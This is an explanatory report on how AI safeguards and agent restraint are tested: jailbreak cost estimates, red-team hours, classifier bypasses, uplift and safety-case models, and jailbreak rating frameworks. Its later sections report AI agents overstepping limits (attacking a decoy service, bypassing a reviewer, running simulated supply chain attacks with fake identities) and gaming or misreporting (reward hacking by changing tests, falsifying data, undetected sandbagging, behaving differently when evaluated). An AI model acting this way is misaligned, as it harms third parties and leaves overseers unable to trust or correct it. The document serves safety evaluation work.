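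A jailbreak in any one of the five domains would cost an attacker about $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. A jailbreak in a particular domain would cost more, between $102 and $206 for Grok and between $307 and $581 for Gemini. These ranges exclude biology because FAR.AI found no jailbreaks there. Without the cheap eight-request screen, the cost of a cyber jailbreak for Gemini rises from $581 to about $6,200. When Timm and colleagues varied the screen and the other settings, the models stayed in the same order even though the dollar amounts changed.

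The formula doesn't work for Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, because the number of attacks tried before one succeeds would be infinite. The researchers again apply the rule of three. They calculate the cost as if about three of the tested attacks had worked, which is the largest number still plausible after a result of zero. This gives a lower bound on the cost of $14,200, with 95% confidence.

The same $14,200 bound appears for every combination of model and domain in which FAR.AI found nothing, including biology for Grok and Gemini. The bound reflects how far the search went, so a system that would cost a million dollars to break gets the same figure as one that would cost $15,000. The matching figures therefore don't show that Grok's biology safeguards are as strong as Fable 5's.

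The estimates also assume an attacker who already has FAR.AI's library of attack components, its test requests and its graders, and who pays only for use of the model. They leave out the attacker's time, the cost of building the tools, and new accounts to replace those that the company bans. For people without such tools, Timm and colleagues advise using the figures to compare models, not as actual prices. But the estimates also assume that the attacker searches at random and never learns from a failure. An expert could need far fewer attempts and break Fable 5 for less than $14,200.

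### How long experts take

Professional red-teamers often measure a safeguard by the working time they need to defeat it. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, compares two leading systems released six months apart. An expert needed ten minutes to find a publicly known jailbreak and use it to get answers to biological misuse requests from the earlier system. The later system took more than seven hours and required a new jailbreak. The two attacks worked about equally well, but the second took about 40 times as much expert effort. The institute expects a novice would take far longer.

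Even so, the institute found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested. The jailbroken systems answered nearly as accurately as a similarly capable model without safeguards. The 40-fold increase also comes from just two systems in biology, one of the most heavily defended subjects. The institute usually found jailbreaks much more easily in other subjects, and basic attacks that anyone could look up worked on some recent systems.

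In May 2026, a New York Times report carried by The Indian Express described the institute's red team getting hacking advice from OpenAI's newest ChatGPT model in about six hours. The earlier seven-hour figure was for biology, so the shorter time doesn't necessarily mean that progress had stalled. Six hours for cyber could even be an improvement, since the institute had previously found other subjects much easier than biology. The two times aren't really comparable, though, because the newspaper doesn't give the number of requests or the success rate that the team required.

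Attackers who adapt to a system's responses generally do better than tests with static attacks suggest.

Giving the number of expert hours is also a more honest way to report a pass. A team that spent four hours on the system that took the institute more than seven would have found nothing, and might have reported that the safeguards held. "No universal jailbreak in four hours" would have been accurate and let readers judge how much reassurance to take from it. To be useful, the report would also have to describe the attackers' skill, what they knew about the safeguards, and what would have counted as success.

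### When a second test overturns the first

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are filters that check prompts and responses against written rules about what content to allow. In their first large test, red-teamers spent thousands of hours attacking a prototype, and none found a universal jailbreak. Anthropic then revised the filters, partly because the prototype refused too many harmless requests. In February 2025 it invited the public to attack the new version by getting answers to a series of forbidden questions. A few people got through the whole series, and one of them used a universal jailbreak.

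Someone in the new crowd may have had an idea that the original red-teamers lacked. But the filters had also changed, and a filter that lets more harmless requests through may be easier to bypass. The two tests can't separate these explanations. Either way, thousands of hours without a universal jailbreak did not mean that the next version would withstand the next group of attackers.

Anthropic kept the approach and deployed the classifiers with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, but FAR.AI still found critical vulnerabilities in that model's safeguards. In 2026 Anthropic's researchers published a more efficient version, Constitutional Classifiers++. Timm and colleagues cite it in their advice to monitor a model's internal signals as well as its text. They attribute the strength of the most robust safeguards in their comparison to more than a year of repeated work on several layers of defence. The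 February 2025 jailbreak would have been useful in that work because it gave Anthropic a specific weakness to fix, which engineers don't get when a safeguard passes a test.

### Longer conversations

FAR.AI sends each attack as a single message, sometimes with a follow-up whose wording stays the same whatever the model's reply. A person can read the reply, notice what led to the refusal and try a different approach.

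Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (13 November 2026) recommends how to design, run and report safety tests. Ryan, in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*, quotes its warning that people extract harmful information gradually, so that "a model that handles the first message well may respond inappropriately by the fifth". Business Standard describes one of Anthropic's examples, in which a user presents a romance scam as an attempt to help a recently widowed relative find a financially secure partner. Each question may seem harmless, and only the whole conversation reveals the plan to exploit someone vulnerable.

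Anthropic recommends having a second AI model play the user and respond to what the tested model writes, so that conversations can develop differently each time, as they do with people. If the tested model gives an inappropriate reply at any point, it fails the whole conversation. This strict rule is sensible because a later refusal doesn't take back information the user already has. But a model has more chances to fail in twenty messages than in five, so failure rates from conversations of different lengths aren't directly comparable.

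Cisco's *proprietary problems* (2026) found that attacks spread over several messages had some success against every leading model it tested, including recent ones from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Amazon and xAI. The lowest success rate was 7.89%, for Amazon's Nova 2 Lite. Cisco sells security products, so it has a commercial interest in finding weaknesses. The paper also warns that a low average can hide one strategy that works much better than the rest. A cluster of working attacks within FAR.AI's 23 strategies presents the same problem.

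Other evidence suggests that extra steps don't weaken refusals by themselves. *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (2026) compared how often eight models refused harmful tasks after a single exchange and during longer work with tools. The two rates differed by 6.3 percentage points on average. Four models refused more often in the longer test, and the other four less often. The researchers treat the comparison as indicative only, because the prompts and tools also differed.

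This is consistent with Anthropic's warning, which is about a user who keeps changing the request. In agent tests of this sort, most of the additional steps are the model using its tools. A test for the danger Anthropic describes has to continue after the model refuses. *BLINDSPOT* (2026), a benchmark for agents that carry out long tasks, includes a "post-refusal failure rate", which measures whether a safe first refusal holds up under continued pressure.

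*BLINDSPOT* also repeats each test, because an agent may act differently each time it runs the same task, and a single run can underestimate how often it fails. Suppose an agent breaks a rule in 5% of runs. A tester who runs the task once has a 95% chance of recording a pass, but an attacker who tries 20 times has a 64% chance of at least one success if the runs are independent. An attacker loses very little by trying again unless the company notices and closes the account.

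### New versions and new ways in

A test result applies to the system the testers attacked, and companies replace their systems quickly. FAR.AI tested Fable 5 in July 2026. By November Anthropic had moved on to a newer version, the subject of thezvi's *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. FAR.AI's zero is useful background for assessing Fable 5.2, but it isn't a result for that model.

A more capable model doesn't automatically have stronger safeguards either. The UK AI Security Institute compared models' scores on a difficult science benchmark with how well they withstood attacks from a public competition. Differences in capability accounted for less than 10% of the variation in robustness. The institute attributes the strength of safeguards mostly to how much effort companies put into building and testing them. It adds that a more capable model can even be easier to attack if its filters haven't kept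 up, because the user and the model may communicate in a language or code that a weaker filter can't interpret.

A company can also offer the same model in several ways. FAR.AI used the companies' ordinary online services for developers. Some companies also let customers fine-tune a model (train it further on their own examples) or use it without some of the usual filters. The UK AI Security Institute warns that these forms of access may create weaknesses that are hard to fix. A company that offers them needs to test each one separately.

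If no one gets past an online service's safeguards in a test, that result matters least once the developer releases the model's weights. Anyone who downloads the model can run it without the developer's filters and monitors, and the UK AI Security Institute found that basic techniques can also cheaply remove the refusals trained into the model.

A company also can't repair copies of a model that people have already downloaded, whereas it can respond to a reported jailbreak of an online service by adding a filter or retraining the model for every user. A test that sends harmful requests to an unmodified open-weight model therefore measures a safeguard that an attacker can remove. It would be more informative to measure how much money and skill someone needs to retrain the model until it complies, and how capable it still is afterwards.

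One possible defence is to remove dangerous material from the training data, so that the model never learns it and can't reveal it even if it stops refusing. The UK AI Security Institute reports early evidence that this can prevent some harmful capabilities while preserving useful ones, but it is still unclear how precisely developers can target the removal or how well it works in practice.

Open-weight models also limit how long a strong result for a private model matters. The institute's December 2025 report estimated that open-weight models were four to eight months behind the best private ones, and the cost of building a model with any given capability keeps falling. Someone who can't get past the safeguards of a leading service may only have to wait for an open-weight model with the same capability. The institute still values the delay because it gives governments and other defenders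 time to prepare before the capability becomes cheap and widely available.

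## How much protection is enough to release a system?

If an expert needs seven hours to jailbreak a system, its developer still has to decide whether seven hours is enough. That delay might stop someone acting on impulse, but probably not someone who has spent months preparing. According to the AI Security Institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable*, developers need a way to measure how strong their safeguards are and a threshold on that measure for each level of risk.

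The institute helped work out one way to supply both. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) follows a hypothetical developer from its red-team tests to a decision about release. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated use. The system in this example is an online AI assistant that, without safeguards, could give a novice real help in causing large-scale harm. A novice is someone with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000 to spend. The developer has to show that, with safeguards on, the harm the assistant is expected to add stays below a threshold, T.

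### Measuring how long safeguards delay an attacker

Specialists in the threat start by writing a set of harmful requests that represents what a novice would need to ask along the way. When a threat has too many possible routes to cover, Clymer and colleagues suggest choosing tasks that are especially easy or especially close to innocent work. Someone who can't jailbreak the assistant for those tasks probably can't do it for the others.

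A red team then tries to get the answers out of the protected assistant. Its members can reword requests, split them into parts or start with the ones that look easiest, and they submit whatever useful text they obtain. Each submission gets a score from 0 to 1, where 1 means it is as helpful as the answer the assistant would give without safeguards. For each red-teamer, the developer plots the time spent evading safeguards against the number of requests fulfilled.

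The developer needs a curve because a single average can hide how the time an attacker needs depends on the number of answers they want. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one red-teamer gets nothing for 30 hours, then finds a universal jailbreak and fulfils all 60 requests in the next two hours. Another never finds one but gets an answer every hour. The universal jailbreak is faster for an attacker who needs all 60 answers, taking 32 hours instead of 60, but an attacker who needs only three would do better with the other method, which takes three hours.

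The red team has to be at least as capable as the novices it stands in for, or the test will make the safeguards look stronger than they are. Clymer and colleagues would hire contractors with a record of bypassing safeguards, pay them a bonus for succeeding, and let them buy jailbreaks on black markets as a novice could. The contractors shouldn't own shares in the company, because they would then profit from a release that a successful bypass might delay.

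The developer tests account bans separately, because banned red-teamers would spend their time opening new accounts instead of looking for jailbreaks. It tells red-teamers when they would have lost an account and adds a time penalty. To find the right penalty, a different red team measures how long it takes to get a new account past the developer's identity checks. If a jailbreak took ten hours and triggered three bans, and each ban added four hours, the developer would record 22 hours. Specialists have to estimate how long any illegal methods would take, because the red team can't try them.

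The test also needs a different repair schedule. The hypothetical developer normally retrains its filters every 24 hours on newly discovered jailbreaks. A red-teamer with a new universal jailbreak could get through the whole list of requests before the next repair, whereas a real novice could use only a few answers a day. During the test, the developer therefore makes repairs after every three fulfilled requests or every 24 hours, whichever comes first. It then combines the red-teamers' curves into one estimate of how long it would take to get a given number of answers.

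### Turning delay into risk

Some results need little further analysis. If jailbreaking the assistant takes longer than its answers would save, specialists can easily judge that a novice has no reason to bother. For less obvious cases, Clymer and colleagues built an uplift model, a calculation of how much the assistant adds to the harm people would cause anyway:

uplift = risk with the protected assistant − risk without the assistant

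In each situation,

risk = attempts per year × damage per success × average chance of success

The average chance of success depends on how long people keep trying. Specialists estimate how the chance grows with the time someone invests, both without the assistant and with an unprotected version of it. They also estimate how much time people are willing to invest. The red team's results then stretch the curve for the unprotected assistant:

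chance with safeguards at time (r/Q + E(r)) = chance without safeguards at time r/Q

Here r is the number of requests, Q is the number a novice makes per day, and E(r) is the extra time needed to evade the safeguards for r requests. Suppose a novice needs to make 60 requests and makes three a day. Without safeguards, this takes 20 days. If evading the safeguards adds 40 days, the novice has to work for 60 days to reach the same chance of success. Safeguards reduce risk in this model by making the project take so long that some people give up.

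### A small example with invented numbers

All of the numbers in this example are made up. Suppose that 100 people attempt misuse in a year, and that 1% of those who get the assistant's help succeed. The safeguards impose either a one-hour or a forty-hour barrier, and anyone who gives up at the barrier causes no harm. The expected number of successes is

100 × share who persist × 0.01

If 20% persist through a one-hour barrier, the developer should expect 0.2 successes a year, or one every five years on average. If 2% persist through a forty-hour barrier, it should expect 0.02, or one every fifty years. If the threshold is 0.05 successes a year, the developer could release the assistant only with the forty-hour barrier.

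The red team can measure the one hour and the forty hours, but it can't measure how many malicious people would persist. That share is probably the least known input. Capability tests provide some evidence about the chance of success, and past crimes provide some about the number of attempts, but few people have ever been in a position to watch would-be attackers decide whether to spend forty hours on a chatbot. The decision can change with this one guess:

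| Barrier | Share who persist | Expected successes a year | Below 0.05? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One hour | 20% | 0.2 | No |
| Forty hours | 1% | 0.01 | Yes |
| Forty hours | 2% | 0.02 | Yes |
| Forty hours | 5% | 0.05 | Exactly at the threshold |
| Forty hours | 10% | 0.1 | No |

The last four rows all describe the same safeguards and the same red-team result.

The share of people who persist also depends on whom the developer counts. Clymer and colleagues count an attempt only if the person spends more than two weeks on it. Few people that committed would give up after an hour, so a 20% share would be much too low. If 90% persisted, the one-hour barrier would leave 0.9 expected successes a year.

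Errors in the inputs multiply. If the number of attempts, the share who persist and the chance of success could each be three times too high or too low, the estimate is 0.02 but the true figure could be anywhere from about 0.0007 to 0.54. Comparisons between safeguards are less affected by these errors. The number of attempts and the chance of success are the same for both barriers, so they cancel out, and the conclusion that the forty-hour barrier is ten times better depends only on the two guesses about persistence.

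The example so far doesn't subtract the successes people would have had without the assistant, as the full model does. Suppose that people who don't get the assistant's help carry on without it, and that 0.1% of them succeed. The assistant then adds only 0.9 percentage points to the chance of success, and the uplift behind the forty-hour barrier is 100 × 0.02 × 0.009, or 0.018. If 0.9% could succeed without help, the uplift would fall to 0.002. A developer can therefore make its product look safer by assuming that attackers already have good alternatives. Which baseline to compare a system with was still an open question in *Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft.

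### After release

Because new jailbreaks keep appearing after release, Clymer and colleagues have the developer continue testing, for example through a bug bounty. The developer enters each new result into the uplift model, which gives a running estimate of risk. If the estimate is heading above T, the developer has a month to strengthen the safeguards or, in an extreme case, restrict access to the assistant.

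In the invented example, a published jailbreak that reduced the barrier from forty hours to one would raise expected successes from 0.02 to 0.2 a year. The increase wouldn't be immediate if each project took months. To estimate how long a developer has to respond, Clymer and colleagues simulate many novices who begin at random times. All safeguards fail at a chosen moment, and anyone partway through a project continues at the faster, unprotected rate. With their example settings, risk takes three months to exceed the threshold, so responding within one month would be soon enough.

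They acknowledge that the month is arbitrary, and the three months depend on the simulation's settings. The simulation also assumes that a published jailbreak doesn't increase the number of attempts. If news of the jailbreak attracted more people, the developer would have less time.

This approach suits harms that need weeks of work and many answers. It is hard to apply when someone could do serious damage in a few days with a handful of requests, because the developer may not have time to react. Clymer and colleagues leave such fast-moving threats as an open problem. Some cyberattacks may be among them, particularly when an AI agent carries out the attack.

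### How much of the argument is judgement?

A safety case breaks its main claim into smaller ones and lists the evidence for each, so a critic can say which part is weak. In this one, the only evidence listed for several important claims is "expert assessment". These include the claims that the requests represent what novices would ask, and that both the estimates fed into the uplift model and the assumptions behind the simulation are cautious. However careful the red team's measurements are, the developer needs these opinions to turn them into a risk estimate.

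The experts may also have a reason to be optimistic. The safety case sets detailed conditions to prevent red-teamers from having a financial interest in a release, but it lists no similar condition for the experts who estimate the number of attempts or the chance of success. A developer that wants to release its product could choose experts who expect few attempts. It would be better to apply the same rule to both groups and to publish the range of the experts' estimates instead of a single number.

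One could object that a formula full of guesses is worse than openly admitting ignorance, because a result such as 0.02 looks like a measurement. Clymer and colleagues accept much of this. They call theirs a toy model with highly uncertain inputs and advise caution when a conclusion depends heavily on its details, but they still think an uncertain model is usually more helpful than none. The invented example gives this view some support. The formula shows that the release decision depends on whether more than 5% of attackers would persist for forty hours, even though it can't establish that the true risk is 0.02. People can argue about that 5% threshold and perhaps gather evidence on whether attackers would exceed it.

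Clymer and colleagues also suggest choosing inputs that overstate the risk. They write that some of the model's assumptions are false, but that a developer can make all of them err on the side of caution. But the inputs are multiplied together, so tripling each of three to be safe raises the estimate 27-fold, and the developer could hold back a system that posed little danger. They warn that excessive caution could amount to "crying wolf" and leave reliable but less conservative tests to future work.

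### Rating a single jailbreak

An uplift model estimates the risk from a whole system, but a security team that receives twenty jailbreak reports has the more immediate problem of deciding what to fix first. In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum released Version 1.0 of its Jailbreak Rating Framework, a shared method for rating jailbreaks that get past a model's cybersecurity safeguards. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* compares the framework to CVSS, which security teams already use to rate flaws in ordinary software.

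A jailbreak receives four scores from 0 to 3. Capability gain and capability scope measure its severity, while ease of deployment and ease of discovery measure how likely someone is to find and use it. Tom's Hardware describes the two ends of each scale:

| Score | Meaning of 0 | Meaning of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | No improvement on existing models and tools | Similar to the model without safeguards |
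| Capability scope | Works for one specific action or target | Works across at least two unrelated kinds of cyberattack without redesign |
| Ease of deployment | A highly skilled person has to steer it | A novice can use it to automate an attack with little effort |
| Ease of discovery | Needs expensive computing, privileged access or special infrastructure | Anyone can look it up and use it |

The scores combine into a rating from low to critical. Capability gain counts the most, and it sets both a floor and a ceiling for the rating. So a jailbreak that gives attackers nothing new can't get a high rating, even if anyone can find and use it. For example, attackers can already pay black-market services to flood a website with traffic until it stops working. A jailbroken model that did this no better would score 0 for capability gain. It would score higher if it made the attack more effective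 than those services do.

The Forum still expects companies to handle a jailbreak that scores 0 through their usage policies and ordinary security ratings.

The baseline rises as other tools improve, so the same jailbreak could score high one year and zero two years later. Anthropic published an early draft of a similar scale in July 2026, and its appendix gives the example of Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that let a model discover the flaw that month, before any other tool could, would have been severe. The same jailbreak would score zero today, because every security scanner already detects the flaw.

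Anthropic's draft also has four scores, and the scoring stops if capability gain is zero. The sum of the scores places a jailbreak in one of five bands, each meant to be several times more serious than the one below. Reviewers can't lower the result, but they can raise it if they think the formula understates the danger, for example when a narrow or unreliable jailbreak has revealed a critical flaw in common software. Tom's Hardware found the two scales strikingly similar but could not confirm whether Anthropic, a founding member of the Forum, had helped to design the later one.

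The Forum's framework is still a draft. Kumari reports in *Explained* that the Forum plans to test it on different jailbreaks and asked for public comments by 21 December 2026. According to Tom's Hardware, the Forum advises against relying on the system in the meantime. The framework also covers only cyber misuse, so a jailbreak that produced dangerous biological advice would have no rating.

Even with a finished version, a developer couldn't decide whether to release a system from the ratings alone, because they describe only jailbreaks that someone has already found, and the decision also has to allow for those that nobody has found yet. The ratings would be more useful after release. A developer could commit in advance to restricting access within a day of confirming a critical jailbreak. This would suit fast cyberattacks better than a one-month response, and it wouldn't require anyone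 to guess how many attackers there are. The developer would still face the baseline problem of judging what attackers could do with other tools.

### Attackers who can use another model

FAR.AI raises a different objection in its press release *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026). Strong protection at one company isn't sufficient for public safety, because an attacker can move to another model when one refuses.

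The alternatives vary widely. In December 2026 the AI safety company Gray Swan launched a public tracker of independent test results. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that open-weight models were generally easier to manipulate than closed ones. Within 15 prompt injection attempts, attackers compromised Google's Gemini 4 Argon 2.3% of the time and Nvidia's open Nemotron 3.5 Super VL 94.3% of the time. These figures are only indirect evidence about jailbreaks, in which the user is the attacker.

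Strong safeguards can still reduce risk when attackers are able to switch to another assistant, because an attacker who leaves a more capable assistant for a weaker one gets less help. The uplift model accounts for switching in its baseline, where the risk without a new assistant includes whatever people can already do with competing assistants.

This treatment of rivals is reasonable for estimating how much risk one product adds, but it can justify releasing a model with weak safeguards. If a poorly protected model is already on sale, a new one that is no more capable adds almost no risk by this calculation, even if it is poorly protected too. Small additions can also accumulate. If ten companies each stayed just below a threshold of 0.05 expected successes a year and attracted different attackers, together they could add almost 0.5. The Jailbreak Rating Framework has a similar problem,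 because a jailbreak's score falls once other models offer the same capability, even though the capability is no less dangerous.

No single developer can solve this by setting a better threshold for itself. Someone would have to set a limit for the whole industry, or at least a minimum that every company must meet.

### Who sets the threshold?

Clymer and colleagues describe how a developer can compare the risk from its system with a threshold, T, but they don't set a value for T. It could be a number of deaths a year or an amount of financial damage. They suggest choosing T so that the protected system is about as risky as a less capable system without safeguards. This is a practical way to turn a company's existing risk levels into numbers, but it only helps if the company judged the less capable system correctly.

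Companies already publish frameworks for managing severe risks. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) explains that these set capability thresholds, the points at which a model is capable enough to enable serious harm and the company has to add safeguards. Companies need a separate threshold to determine how strong those safeguards must be. Every member of the Forum lists advanced cyber threats as a key risk, but the Forum acknowledges that setting thresholds for them can be difficult.

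The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had published fuller frameworks as legal deadlines approached in the United States and Europe. It also judged that the frameworks had "weak teeth", in part because they sometimes lacked numerical thresholds and didn't make clear who had the authority to decide. Without a number fixed in advance, a company can decide that its test results are good enough after seeing them.

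A threshold for harm also doesn't account for over-refusal. For Claude Fable 5, Anthropic widened what it calls the safety margin, the range of probably harmless cybersecurity requests that its filters block as a precaution. Red-team tests cannot determine how many such refusals are worth accepting for a given reduction in risk. The Forum's 2025 report acknowledges that decisions about acceptable trade-offs need public discussion and a wide range of views, although companies currently make most of them on their own.

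*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), an American policy proposal, would give the government part of this decision. Federal agencies and national laboratories would define hazard levels for AI and the safeguards each level requires, as the United States already does for nuclear facilities and dangerous pathogens. The levels would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. The agencies would have six months to publish them, which is a short time to agree on numbers that the industry has struggled to set. The proposal would also place independent examiners inside the companies.

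FAR.AI has taken a more modest approach. Its Minimal Standard for Safeguards, published with the leaderboard, defines attacks that any leading model should withstand. All of them use public techniques that other developers have already learned to block. A company can check whether it meets the standard without estimating how many attackers exist or how patient they are. As with the leaderboard, passing doesn't prove that a model is secure, but failing would be a good reason to delay a release, since competitors have already shown how to fix the weakness.

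## Can a model's own restraint be tested if it may know it is being tested?

Jailbreak ratings and uplift models address the risk from users who mean harm. An agent can also do damage while working for an honest user, if it takes an unauthorised step to finish the job. To measure how often this happens, testers give an agent a task with a stated scope and a tempting way to exceed it, then run the task many times and count the runs in which the agent does so. They often make the task very hard or impossible, since an agent that can finish legitimately has little reason to exceed the scope.

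The AI Security Institute calls it cheating when a model takes an out-of-scope or explicitly prohibited action to achieve its goal. According to Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026), the institute found in July 2026 that every model it tested tried to cheat at least some of the time on its cybersecurity evaluations. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 12.6% of tests.

### Four tests from the developer

OpenAI wrote a harsher test after its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, while working on difficult problems from ExploitGym. ExploitGym is an academic set of hacking challenges in which an agent must capture a "flag", a piece of text hidden in the target system. For the new test, OpenAI picked the hardest problems and hid a second flag in a nearby service that the agent had no permission to attack. Reaching this decoy, or honeypot, takes about as much work as solving an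 easier ExploitGym problem, so an agent is unlikely to do it by accident.

Two other tests begin just after the agent meets a barrier. In one, a second model has rejected a command as unsafe and told the agent not to try anything similar. In the other, the agent has run into a warning, such as an access error. A fourth test gives the agent tasks in ordinary office software, with ambiguous instructions and complicated permissions. Every task can be completed safely, and the test counts unintended outcomes such as unauthorised purchases or leaked data.

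| Test | What counts as a failure | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honeypot | A substantial attack on the decoy | 55.4% | 0% |
| Rejected command | Retrying it or bypassing the reviewer | 5% | 0% |
| Warning | Looking for a way round it | 64% | 19% |
| Office tasks | Any unintended outcome | 18.8% | 3.4% |

All four tests ran without the safeguards used in production, and the newer model did much better in all of them. When OpenAI gave the models the policy that its users get by default, which tells a model when to stop and ask for approval, Sol's failure rate on the office tasks fell from 18.8% to 8.0% and Astra's from 3.4% to 3.0%.

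### The British simulation

The AI Security Institute tested Astra before its release and got the opposite ranking. In its simulation, an agent faces a difficult cybersecurity exercise, earlier attempts have failed, and internet access happens to be on. The agent can keep working on the exercise or go outside its scope and try a supply chain attack, which means planting harmful code in software that other people rely on. The institute based the scenario on recent cases in which models had attacked real open-source projects. In the test, other language models simulated the result of every action, so nothing could reach a real network.

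According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), 29.2% of Astra's runs included a complete supply chain attack, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol and none for the older GPT-5.5. Astra also created fake identities to deceive developers and used fake accounts to argue against accurate security reviews.

The institute had switched off the cyber classifiers, the filters OpenAI uses to block this sort of activity, but the model still had whatever restraint it had learned in training. The 29.2% therefore measures that restraint in a situation designed to strain it. It doesn't estimate how often a customer's agent would attack someone, since that agent would have the classifiers on and would rarely face such a situation.

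The wording of the scope strongly affected how often Astra carried out the behaviour. In the results OpenAI published with the model, Astra did so in 60 of 499 runs (12%) when the instructions didn't mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. OpenAI published these figures more than three weeks before the 29.2%, and it isn't clear why they are lower, so a reader shouldn't assume that they measure the same thing. But the drop from 60 to 2 suggests that Astra mostly obeys a clear prohibition and goes wrong when it has to infer one, and real users seldom list everything an agent mustn't do. The drop also fits OpenAI's own diagnosis of its coding agents, which tend to assume that an action is allowed unless someone has unambiguously forbidden it.

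Astra also often asked for permission, which neither of the older models did. It received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement, and it sometimes took this as approval, even in runs where it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. People who leave agents to work unattended may well set up similar replies, and few of them would expect "best judgement" to include attacking strangers. One could still argue that the reply gave Astra some discretion and that the test was unfair.

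Astra did better than Sol on the honeypot but worse in the simulation. Part of the reason may be skill, since a supply chain attack takes many steps and a weaker model could try one and fail. Skill can't be the whole explanation, because the institute found that Astra engaged in a range of unsanctioned activities more often, as well as completing more attacks. OpenAI says that it penalises cheating and unauthorised actions in training but didn't build training exercises to match the honeypot. It also notes that the honeypot covers only two planted services, so a score of zero is weak evidence of how a model would respond to other temptations. The British result illustrates this limit of the honeypot test.

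### Comparing companies

Developers run most of the published tests of this kind, usually on their own models. Gray Swan's public Frontier Hazard Tracker independently compares models from many developers. Two of its 17 benchmarks are relevant to agents that overstep.

The first is reward hacking, which iAfrica describes as exploiting loopholes to score well without completing the task. For example, a programming agent might change the tests so that its faulty code passes. Across 25 scenarios, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did this 0.8% of the time, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 did it 4.1% of the time, xAI's Grok 4.7 did it 50.9% of the time, and Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash did it 62.8% of the time. Differences this large are unlikely to be due to chance, but with only 25 scenarios, the exact rates depend on which loopholes Gray Swan chose to include.

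The second is prompt injection, where Google's and Nvidia's models were even further apart. A high score here means that outsiders can get the agent to exceed its limits, while a high score for reward hacking means that it does so unprompted. Google's results show why the two need separate tests. Its Gemini 4 models did best on prompt injection, but its smaller Gemini 3.8 Flash did badly on reward hacking.

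Gray Swan says that it funds its public evaluations independently and controls the findings, but it has ties to the companies it ranks. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), who reported on a public prompt injection competition, include staff of Gray Swan, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. Gray Swan also worked with OpenAI to test Astra and developed 12 new benchmarks with Nvidia's help. Despite that partnership, Nvidia's model came last on prompt injection.

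### How testers detect that a model has recognised a test

All of these figures could be misleading if the model recognised the test and behaved differently as a result. Researchers usually look for this recognition, called evaluation awareness, in the model's chain of thought, the text it produces while working towards an answer. A second model searches this text for remarks about being tested. In September 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, reported that the share of responses with such remarks rose from 2% to 20.6% over an experimental OpenAI training run.

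The rates in 2026 are often higher. Apollo tested a nearly final version of GPT-6 Astra in six environments designed to reveal deception and sabotage. The model mentioned being evaluated in 41.1% of samples at a very high reasoning setting and in 50.6% at the maximum. GPT-5.5 did so in 27.7% of samples at the same very high setting. OpenAI found a rate of only 9.6% when it ran Astra on realistic coding tasks, so the rate depends on the test as well as the model. OpenAI says that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra, according to thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

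Recognising a test doesn't necessarily change what a model does. An agent working on a hacking challenge will almost certainly recognise it as an exercise, but may not suspect that a nearby service is a decoy. OpenAI therefore also measures something narrower. It calls reasoning about how the model will be graded, rewarded or monitored "metagaming", and uses "oversight gaming" for when the model acts on that reasoning in a way that undermines the result. A monitor has to judge from the chain of thought whether the reasoning led to the action, and OpenAI acknowledges that this judgement doesn't establish cause.

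### How much is a clean result worth?

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model breaks its limits in 10% of the runs it takes to be real and never in a run it recognises as a test. If it recognises a share s of 100 test runs, the chance that testers see no failures at all is

0.9^(100 × (1 − s))

| Share of runs recognised | Chance of a clean result |
|---|---|
| None | 0.003% |
| 50% | 0.5% |
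| 90% | 35% |
| 95% | 59% |
| All | 100% |

If the model recognises half of the tests, the other half will still almost certainly expose it, but if it recognises 95%, it will probably pass. If it recognises all of them, it will pass, and testers won't be able to tell it from a model that never oversteps.

On these numbers, Apollo's 50.6% would be tolerable if Astra always mentioned that it had recognised a test. But a model can recognise a test without writing anything about it, so the published rates are closer to a minimum, and the true rates may be much higher. OpenAI found that Astra is better than Sol at controlling what appears in its chain of thought, and can do much more without writing one at all. It also found that Astra, when instructed to, could deliberately underperform on a test (known as sandbagging) without the monitors noticing. OpenAI has no evidence that Astra does this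 unprompted in ordinary use. But if it tried, OpenAI wrote in a passage quoted by Transformer, "we would likely be unable to catch it".

In Apollo's simulated research task, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, whereas Sol had done so in 36 of 100. Apollo said the low rates were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment either way, because of the model's evaluation awareness and because Apollo had only three days for testing. A LessWrong post, *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious*, raises the same objection to the honeypot result and adds that the model could pass many of OpenAI's tests without being better aligned. thezvi would assume that future versions recognise every test unless OpenAI changes course. Rising rates of evaluation awareness don't establish that, but they make it sensible to plan for.

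A model that recognizes a test can also look worse than it is. In the British simulation, Astra often considered that its surroundings might be fake, and sometimes correctly pointed out mistakes in them. If it attacked only when it had correctly concluded that nobody could be hurt, the 29.2% would be much weaker evidence of danger. The AI Security Institute hasn't ruled this out, but it notes that in earlier incidents other companies' models wrongly described parts of their environment as simulated before acting outside their scope. A model that is reckless whenever it believes it is in a simulation is dangerous if that belief is sometimes wrong.

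### More realistic tests and replayed work

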